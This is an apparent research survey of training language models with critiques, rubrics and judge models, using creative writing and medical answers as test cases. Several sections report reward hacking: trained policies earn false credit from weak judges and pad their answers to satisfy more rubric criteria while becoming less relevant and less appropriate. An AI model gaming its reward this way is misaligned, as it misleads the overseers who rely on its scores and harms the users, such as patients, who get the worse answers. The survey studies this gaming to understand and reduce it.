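The critique prompts a revision, and a separate reward determines whether the model learns from it. If the reward comes from a reader's overall judgment, it can reflect voice even when the critic discusses only the ending. For example, if eight revisions all repair the ending, the reader can still prefer the three whose narrator has a vivid voice.

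The denominator, π_ref, determines how much influence the critic's words retain. Suppose it is π(y₁ | x₁), the probability with which the model actually wrote the revision. If A is simply the reward, the formula then reduces to

E[ R(x₀, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x₀)

which is the ordinary objective of earning high rewards on first attempts. The critique has dropped out. It affects which stories the model gets to try during training, but the division compensates exactly, so a critic who only ever talks about endings would not bias the goal at all.

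This version is too unstable to use. On competition mathematics, the probabilities of a whole solution with and without the critique typically differed by a factor of more than 10⁶¹, so a few extreme cases would dominate the average. Song and colleagues therefore leave out the correction, and each step becomes A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀). They accept some bias in return for stable training. In their tests on a logic puzzle and mathematics, leaving out the correction worked better than capping it.

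Without the correction, what the critic tends to comment on again affects what the model learns. If nearly every comment concerns the ending, the model will produce many revisions with new endings and few with a new voice. The reward can favour a lively narrator only if the model produces a revision that has one.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a product recommender that also keeps the critique separate from the reward. A language model plays the customer and reviews each recommended item, and the recommender reads the review and tries again. The reward then depends on what the real customer chose next, not on the review. The recommender can therefore be rewarded for suggesting a book the customer chose, even if no simulated reviewer would think of the customer's reasons. The method improved the accuracy of recommendations on three Amazon datasets.

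### Why the baseline matters

In practice, A is the reward minus a baseline, so that training reinforces results that are better than expected. A common baseline, from a method called GRPO, is the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt. For revisions, this baseline causes a problem when critiques work well. If the model writes eight revisions of a puzzle solution and the critique makes each one correct with probability 0.95, all eight will be correct about 66% of the time. When that happens, every revision's reward equals the average, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the critique, even though every revision was correct.

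Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. If one of eight first attempts succeeded and all eight revisions did, each revision gets A = 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. When all revisions succeed, the signal disappears only if all first attempts also succeed, without the critique.

This choice also affects unnamed qualities, though the paper doesn't discuss that. Write b₀ for the average reward of the first attempts and b₁ for that of the revisions. Then

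R(y₁) − b₀ = [R(y₁) − b₁] + [b₁ − b₀]

The term R(y₁) − b₁ compares revisions with one another, so it can favour the three stories with a living narrator over the other five. The term b₁ − b₀ is the average improvement after criticism. It is the same for all eight stories, so it makes the model imitate every revision, lively or not. Self-distillation therefore combines selection by the reward with imitation of whatever the critique produced. The share of imitation grows as the critique raises the reward more.

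### What happened to the stories

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. Before this training, the model solved 6% of problems in Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying. It solved 37% after reinforcement learning on rewards alone and 80% after self-distillation.

For creative writing, they trained on prompts from *LitBench* and tested the results there and on WritingBench, which also includes tasks such as legal and business writing. Language models did the scoring, on a scale from 1 to 10. An LLM judge rated the *LitBench* stories, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the WritingBench texts against a rubric for each prompt. All the scores are for first attempts, without a critique:

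| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, two attempts with a critique between them | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Feedback Descent | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| Self-distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Feedback prediction | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Self-distillation did best on both. Training with a critique placed between two attempts was much less effective. The model trained that way scored 8.02 on *LitBench* when it could revise after a critique but only 6.41 on first attempts, so it had learned to use criticism but not to do as well without it.

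The table gives good evidence that critiques can make training more effective, but hardly any about voice. Feedback Descent improves the written instructions in the prompt over five rounds, without changing the weights. Using only 20 training examples, it achieved 88% of self-distillation's gain on *LitBench*. This suggests that most of what that judge rewards can be put into a prompt, so its score is a poor way to detect changes in qualities that can't be. WritingBench has a similar limitation, since its judge works from written criteria. A model could have gained two points on *LitBench* whether its narrators became livelier, became duller or stayed the same.

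It is also unclear how much the content of the critiques mattered for stories. For Knights and Knaves and mathematics, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and self-distillation performed worse. An equivalent test for fiction would replace the editor's comments with a bare verdict while keeping the second attempt and the reward.

### Learning to predict the critique

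The other method that Song and colleagues propose treats the comment itself as the text to learn. The model sees a prompt and its own attempt, and training makes the critic's actual comment c more probable. The researchers subtract a penalty for poor predictions from the usual reward objective:

objective = expected reward − λ × E[ −log π(c | x, y) ]

The number λ sets how much the predictions count. The same weights produce both stories and predictions, so what the model learns about recognising faults may help it avoid them, even though training on predictions doesn't include instructions for writing a better story.

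Critiques have the greatest advantage over rewards when success is rare. If a fraction ε of attempts earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt is at most √ε, and finding the right direction to change the weights takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, or roughly a hundred at a success rate of 1%. Critiques provide information about every attempt, including the failures.

This method can also use a comment as vague as "flat". To predict when the editor will write it, the model has to learn what lifeless narrators have in common, so the editor only needs to use the word in the right places.

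If the editor never remarks on voice, her comments can't teach it in this way. The paper's mathematical argument depends on a related assumption, that critiques vary enough to provide information in the directions where rewards provide little. This assumption fails for a quality that doesn't affect the comments. When it holds, predicting critiques moves the model's internal representations in those directions, but Song and colleagues don't prove that the movement raises the reward.

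Feedback prediction scored slightly below self-distillation on writing, above it on the puzzles and one of the two mathematics tests, and about the same on the other. The differences on writing were only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so they are weak evidence about which method suits fiction better.

### Critics that learn from the results

The methods described so far keep the critic fixed. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) train it too, reasoning that a correct comment is useless if the model receiving it can't act on it. An actor model answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises its answer. If the revision is correct, training reinforces the critic's comment as well as the actor's answers.

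Formally, the critic has weights φ and the actor has weights θ. The researchers state a problem with two levels:

choose φ to maximise U(φ, θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) is the best actor for that critic

U is the average reward of the revisions, so the critic should produce comments that work well once the actor has learned to use them.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a pair of one-billion-parameter models reached 35.4% accuracy without this training. Training only the critic gave 38.0%, training only the actor gave 39.6%, and training both gave 41.8%. Adding the two-level formulation raised it to 46.6%. This last gain is a little puzzling because the actor and critic have the same goal, so finding the best actor for each critic and then the best critic is mathematically equivalent to finding the best pair. The formulation may help training search for that pair more effectively.

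These accuracies are for answers revised after a critique, so they show that the writer and critic work well together. Song and colleagues measured what the writer retained once the critic was gone. The gains on the hardest problems also involve very few questions. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, an improvement from 6.7% to 13.3% means four correct answers instead of two.

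A learned critic could do more than a human one to improve qualities that have no name. A human editor writes "flat" because she has no other word for the problem. If the reward came from readers' overall choices, a learned critic could try thousands of comments and keep those that led this particular actor to write livelier narrators. Telling the actor to imagine the narrator talking to his sister might work, even if no one could explain why. But the reward in these experiments depends only on whether answers to mathematics, programming and science questions are correct, so the critic has no reason to comment on anything else.

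Rewarding a critic for results can make it too cautious or too eager for changes. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for school mathematics problems while keeping the actor fixed, and tried several rewards based on the actor's revisions. When they rewarded correct revisions, or improvement from the first answer to the second, critics became cautious. The actor spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't repair many wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a correct one, critics pushed for changes, and the actor spoiled more correct answers.

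In each case, critics became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind. They had partly learned to favour or oppose revision in general instead of diagnosing each answer. A critic of fiction might similarly learn to always ask for a better-prepared ending, even when the real problem is the voice, because that advice usually raises the reward.

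Xi and colleagues propose training the critic first to judge whether an answer is correct and then to help the actor, while continuing to reward accurate judgments. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this improved results by 9.0 points on familiar tasks and 5.7 on others. The method requires knowing which answers are correct. For stories, the nearest substitute would be readers' preferences, so the critic would begin its training with holistic judgments.

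### Reducing the critique to a score

Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of a critique they retain. The methods that retain the most put the full comment in the model's prompt during training, though this may teach the model to obey mistaken comments. Those that retain the least reduce the critique to a single number or a preference between two outputs.

Once a developer reduces a critique to a number, the explanation affects the model only through that number, so how the judge arrives at it is crucial. An overall score given after a critique, as in Writing-Zero, a method for training models to write creatively, can still reflect the narrator's voice, whereas a weighted sum of listed criteria mostly leaves out whatever is not on the list.

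Discarding a critique's words may therefore preserve more of a quality the critic didn't name than keeping them would. In process supervision, people or models score each step of an answer, and training uses only the scores. Tayal and colleagues report that this works much better than scoring the final answer alone, because the scores locate the errors. An editor could similarly score every paragraph of a story. She wouldn't have to explain the scores, so she would have less reason to favor faults she can explain. Such scores are expensive to collect, however, and it is harder to say what makes a paragraph good than what makes a step in a proof valid.

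### When an unnamed quality rises or falls

Suppose the reward measures only a named quality n, such as how well the story prepares its ending, and ignores an unnamed quality t, such as the liveliness of the voice. We can work out what happens to t in an idealised model of training.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The policy that best balances reward and penalty is

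π_β(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β n(y)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger tilt towards n. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d log π_β(y) / dβ = n(y) − E[n]

so an output becomes more probable if it has more of the named quality than the current average. The average of t is the sum of π_β(y) t(y) over all outputs, and it therefore changes at the rate

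dE[t] / dβ = E[t × (n − E[n])] = E[nt] − E[n] E[t] = Cov(n, t)

This is the covariance of the two qualities, which is positive when they tend to occur together in the model's outputs and negative when one tends to occur without the other. The unnamed quality can therefore rise or fall. The same calculation for n gives its variance, which is never negative, so the named quality can't fall.

As an example, let each quality be either present (1) or absent (0). Model A tends to write stories with one quality or the other, while Model B tends to write stories with both or neither. With exp(β) = 3, training triples the weight of every story with a prepared ending and then rescales the probabilities:

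| Story (n, t) | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared ending, lively voice (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Prepared ending, lifeless voice (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Unprepared ending, lively voice (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unprepared ending, lifeless voice (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mean n | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
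| Mean t | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Endings improve by the same amount in both models, but voice gets worse in Model A, where its covariance with endings starts at −0.05, and better in Model B, where it starts at +0.05. The effect of training on qualities the critique doesn't name therefore depends on how they vary with the named ones in the stories the model already writes.

Now suppose the reward is n + t, as it would be for an ideal reader who valued both qualities equally and judged the story as a whole. With the same strength of training, both qualities rise to 0.71 in Model A and to 0.79 in Model B. Compared with training on this reward, training on the named quality produces uneven gains in both models, but a loss only in Model A. Real readers have their own biases, so they would do less well than the ideal reader.

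The covariance also changes during training and can change sign. For example, n might be 0 if a story keeps every unnecessary repetition, 1 if it removes some, and 2 if it removes them all. At first, 60% of stories are at 0, 30% at 1 and 10% at 2. The voice is lively in 20% of the stories at 0, 60% of those at 1 and 30% of those at 2, because removing some repetition makes the narrator more distinctive but removing all of it makes him anonymous. The overall share of lively stories starts at 33%, rises to 39% when exp(β) = 3, falls to 36% when exp(β) = 10, and approaches 30% as training becomes extreme. A developer who checked only the early results would conclude that training against repetition improved the voice.

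The formula assumes that training can adjust each story's probability separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all stories, so reinforcing one also changes the probabilities of others in ways that n doesn't determine. Revising after a critique can also produce stories the original model would almost never have written, and in those stories voice and endings may be related differently. Song and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so nothing in their method held the model to the balance the formula describes.

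Researchers could still measure the covariance before training. They could sample a few hundred stories from the model for each of several prompts, score the endings, and ask readers to compare the voices in pairs. The stories must come from the same model and the same prompt. Human authors who write good endings probably tend to write good voices too, but that doesn't show whether one model's attempts at a given story have livelier voices when they have better endings. Because the relationship can reverse, researchers would need to repeat the measurement during training.

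## What happens when written criteria are the reward

If a reward measures only named qualities, training can improve or worsen the others, depending on how they vary with the named ones in the model's outputs. Training on rubrics shows what happens in practice, because the reward consists only of written criteria. Two teams that trained models on medical rubrics found that the models satisfied more criteria while their answers got worse by other measures. The answers mainly became less relevant and less concise, and the rubrics hardly mentioned either quality, though both are easy to name.

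### Adding up the criteria

A rubric gives each criterion k a weight w_k, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge returns s_k = 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The usual reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts, divided by the highest possible total:

reward = Σ w_k s_k / (sum of the positive weights)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole list with its weights and gives the answer a single score.

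When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, an answer can make up for a serious omission by satisfying the other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a rubric for answering someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are worth 233 points in total. Listing concrete warning signs earns 10 points, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury earns 7. An answer that lists no warning signs but satisfies every other criterion would still get 96% of the reward.

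Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose checking a rubric for this before using it, by computing the largest share of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. A panel of five personas played by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, so some of these cases may just be disagreements between a model and the experts.

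Even well-chosen weights don't fully determine how much each criterion affects the reward. Suppose a judge says yes to 95% of the answers that satisfy a precise criterion and to 5% of those that don't, a difference of 0.9. For a vague criterion such as "the voice is alive", it might say yes to 60% and 40%, a difference of 0.2. If the two criteria have equal weights, actually satisfying the precise one raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as actually satisfying the vague one. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference the reward gain and found that it varies considerably between criteria. Legibility bias could therefore arise even when a rubric lists the hard-to-name quality.

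Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. Even with the correct verdicts available, rescaling made the rankings worse or barely changed them. With Mistral-7B's raw scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With yes-or-no verdicts, it changed by less than a point in either direction. Part of the explanation is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors, by a factor of five for the vague criterion above, so giving more weight to a criterion the judge can't assess mostly adds noise.

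### Errors by the judge

Reward hacking usually means that a policy raises its reward while moving away from what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a rising rubric score can mislead. The judge may credit criteria the answer doesn't satisfy, or the rubric may leave out something important.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score came from the judges.

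Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

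The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

In 36% of the 53,447 false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but didn't state, or overlooked a missing explanation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion specified. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

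Several teams are working on this first problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to observe when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. It measures success by how little the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge. Because both judges check written criteria, this measure would miss a fault that no criterion mentions.

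### Faults that no criterion mentions

Mahmoud and colleagues found such faults even in the medical run with the strong judge. When the three panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
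|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

To find out why, the team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, such as a requirement that the answer contain no incorrect medical statements, carried 8.6%. Over training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for presence criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for absence criteria. It rose most for criteria that require safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

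One likely reason for the extra length is that the policy doesn't have access to the rubric when it answers. In a separate test, the researchers put the criteria in the untrained model's prompt, and it received 75% of the available reward by the panel's verdicts, compared with 25% without the criteria. Training with the weak judge never raised the 25% above 38%. The model could therefore already do most of what the rubrics required, but it lacked information about which criteria would apply. Without the rubric, a policy can raise its score by including everything a rubric might plausibly mention, and few criteria penalise the excess.

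Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing all the ways it might mislead or digress. HealthBench's human-written rubrics show this imbalance too, with 76% of their weight on what an answer should contain. A physician can easily say that an answer rambles once she has read it, but she can't list every possible digression in advance. Rubrics therefore neglect concision because people write them before seeing the answer, as Sadler complained about rubrics in education, and not because people lack words for it.

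The evidence for the loss also has weaknesses. The judges without the rubric still had written criteria, because their instructions named five qualities to rate before giving an overall score. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the untrained model. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The trained model may therefore make more errors mainly because it makes more claims. The extra errors are still bad for a patient, but they don't show that training made each claim more likely to be false.

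The loss was much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues relate the milder results to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but neither the training nor these judges used those rubrics, so they can't explain the ratings. A better explanation may be that the answers to these questions grew less, to about 3,400 characters. The team ran each training configuration only once, so chance may account for some of the results. It compared the panel with human experts on individual criteria, but no person judged which answers were better overall.

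### What the sum encourages

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether adding up the criteria is part of the problem. It trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on RubricHub's medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the usual score on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

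Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, on average over three runs. The answers became almost four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria. One of these criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

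The direction of this result is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge for these scores, matched physicians' verdicts on HealthBench almost as well as physicians matched one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But with a judge from the same family as the training judge, the measured loss of appropriateness was 8 points instead of 28.

Before training, the team also edited 300 of the untrained model's answers to see which changes the reward would encourage. They compared the weighted sum with a reward that puts the same criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. The changes are on a scale of 100:

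| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one more item raises the score by more than seven points. Deleting the most important advice lowers it only slightly, by about as much as a harmless paraphrase raises it. A policy that did both would still score much higher.

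### Making criteria hold together

The arithmetic of a single group shows why grouping could help. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. The policy satisfies the first, a correct decision about urgency, with probability 0.3. It satisfies the other two, advice to rest and advice to drink fluids, with probability 0.9 each, and the three are independent. The expected reward from a sum is

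(0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.7

If any one of the probabilities rises by a small amount d, the reward rises by d/3. The policy gains as much from improving its advice about fluids as from an equal improvement in its decision about urgency, although the urgency decision is probably harder to improve.

If all three criteria must hold, the expected reward is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243

The benefit of raising one probability is now d times the product of the other two. For the decision about urgency, that product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and for each easy criterion it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The same increase in probability therefore brings three times as much benefit on the hard criterion as on an easy one.

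This can leave the policy with too little to learn from. If it made the right decision about urgency only 1% of the time, all eight attempts at a prompt would fail the group of criteria about 94% of the time. All eight would then get the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from that group. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of attempts received identical rewards.

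They then trained models with various changes to the reward. Each result is again an average of three runs, except for the untrained model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
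| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, but one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric, the team's own method, uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The model also adds a condition under which the whole group fails, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent.

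Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. That part of the loss can't come from anything missing from the criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% and giving critical criteria more weight each recovered almost nothing.

Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum helped nearly as much as grouping. The criterion was whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. So another part of the loss came from the rubrics omitting a quality that was easy to name. The rewritten groups and the added criterion together recovered about 60% of the loss. The researchers think their method doesn't recover the rest because the reward still adds up the groups, so the policy can still increase its reward by adding material.

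It is less clear whether conjunction produced the improvement. The judge read all the criteria in a group and returned one verdict, rather than separate verdicts to be multiplied as in the example, so its overall impression of the answer could influence the result. Partial credit for a group worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single score for the whole list. The team therefore doesn't claim that strict conjunction is better. In the edit test, grouping stopped rewarding names but didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. Grouping may have helped partly by restoring some holistic judgment. If so, the sum does harm both by letting criteria compensate for one another and by keeping the judge from considering them together.

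A penalty for moving away from the initial model protected appropriateness only when it was strong. With a strong penalty and the weighted sum, appropriateness reached 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. Training the model to imitate example answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, worked much better and raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score. As with imitating revisions, the model copies whole answers, including merits that no criterion mentions, so the good result may be due more to the quality of the examples than to their selection by score. But this training lowered scores on a test of graduate-level science by 12 points in the larger eight-billion-parameter version.

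Other teams have also moved away from the plain sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer earns nothing for additional criteria until it satisfies the essential ones. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of the dependencies between criteria. By contrast, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied only the method of combining them, and found no consistent improvement. But that study was about evaluation, not training. A sum may rank ordinary answers quite well and still fail after a policy has been trained for hundreds of steps to increase it.

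### Where rubric training improved the answers

Medicine was the worst of the four fields in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The team trained a separate model on a weighted sum in each field, then had two judges compare its answers with the untrained model's. The judges had no rubric and didn't know which model had written which answer. The percentages below leave out ties and cases where a judge changed its mind when the answers swapped places:

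| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% |
| Science | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | 100% | 99% |

In writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. So training on written criteria doesn't always make answers worse overall.

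The disagreement over science is about priorities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers when it judged them as a whole. But when it judged redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A researcher who needs a survey of every method might agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while a student with one specific question might agree with GPT-5.6-luna.

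The team can't explain why writing improved. The writing reward also favored unrequested material, by 18.9 points in the edit test compared with 22.7 in medicine, so on that evidence writing should have gotten worse too. Perhaps the model worked the new material into its texts instead of appending it. The blind judges were instructed to consider usefulness, relevance, fit and length, so their preference is weak evidence about qualities such as a narrator's voice. The trained model also only had to outperform an untrained one with four billion parameters.

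The best-known positive result for written criteria is *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). For each of 130,000 instructions, a language model wrote a checklist of weighted yes-or-no requirements. Qwen2.5-72B scored pairs of answers on every requirement, with help from programs when code could check the requirement. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher weighted average. They also trained models on Qwen2.5-72B's overall scores and on scores from Skywork, a scalar reward model.

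| Benchmark | Untrained | Checklists | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (every requirement met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers follow explicit requirements, and the last two ask a judge which of two answers is better. Checklists were the only method to improve all five. They also beat the same judge's overall scores on all five, including the two that measure general preference. This is close to the comparison needed to test for legibility bias. The checklists did better partly because the judge's overall scores were crude. The judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled mixture of languages.

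The comparison with Skywork, a preference model, looks more like uneven gain. Checklists did better on all three tests of explicit requirements. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it still led by over four points after adjusting for length. We would expect this if written criteria improve the qualities they name and a preference model captures more of the rest. But the evidence is only suggestive, because Skywork differs from the checklist judge in size and training, and language models judged the answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

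In early experiments with the checklists, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team then added a requirement, at full weight, that every answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and suit the context. The successful version therefore included a criterion much like the one that helped in medicine. It also used pairs of answers that the model had written before training, which gave the policy less opportunity to find new ways of exploiting the reward.

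### Adding criteria during training

People notice some faults only when a model commits them, so it may help to write new criteria as training proceeds. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, developed a way to do this:

1. The current policy answers a prompt eight times, and an earlier version of it does the same.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
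3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with weights and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the policy trains on the result.

One example in the paper is a question about how to detect carbon dioxide, for which the rubric requires only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, although one adds an unnecessary remark about solubility and the other adds a useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the answers can reveal both differences. The method found several criteria in training, including one against over-specification and over-enumeration, the fault that spoiled the medical answers.

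Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true value of an answer is

U = w_E · f_E + w_I · f_I

where f_E holds the yes-or-no verdicts on the listed criteria, f_I holds those on the unlisted ones, and w_E and w_I are their weights. Training uses only the first part, so each step omits the average of ∇ log π(y | x) × (w_I · f_I). The unlisted criteria can't change an answer's value by more than the sum of their absolute weights, ‖w_I‖₁, and the size of the omitted step is therefore at most

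√E[‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²] × ‖w_I‖₁

Listing a missing criterion moves its weight from the second part of U to the first, which lowers this limit. The true error may be far below the limit, and the formula can't show whether leaving a quality off the list harms that quality.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward. These are its win rates on AlpacaEval against a fixed opponent, before and after an adjustment for length:

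| Reward | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall score from o3-mini | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, with a fixed requirement against excess | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, with criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics seem to raise the win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removes the whole gain. After the adjustment, the criteria added during training raised the win rate by about two points, and the fixed requirement, which the team borrowed from the checklist study, did equally well. Much of the new criteria's benefit on AlpacaEval could therefore come from having some criterion against padding. A second version of the method, which compared the policy with the original model, reached 31.5%. The new criteria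 had a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard, with 56.5% against 53.8% for the fixed requirement.

Developers can also look for a rubric's defects before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. But if they wait until the policy has changed, they can see its new habits. If a model begins to end every story with a moral, a comparison with its earlier stories will show this, and they can add a criterion against it.

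Such a remedy works for qualities like relevance and concision, which a model can describe once it has two answers to compare. A lifeless voice is harder to fix this way because the model may not notice that the voice has changed. Even if it does, it may only be able to write that the narrator should sound alive, which is little help to a judge that can't tell whether a voice sounds alive.

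## Creative writing as a test case

If training on stated criticism neglects qualities that critics can't put into words, fiction should show it clearly. Stories were one of only two cases where Spangher and colleagues found good evidence of an articulability gap that shortcuts don't explain. Several teams have since trained writing models on different signals, including critics' verdicts, rubrics, people's choices, published novels and professional edits. The teams also changed other things, so comparing their results is only a rough substitute for an experiment that varies the signal alone.

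### Rewards from a critic

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic model for Chinese creative writing. Given two texts written for the same request, the critic sets out principles that suit the request, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. The team rewarded the critic for giving the higher score to the text people had preferred. To train the writing model, they had it write several responses to each request and picked one at random as a reference. A response earned +1 if the critic scored it above the reference and −1 otherwise.

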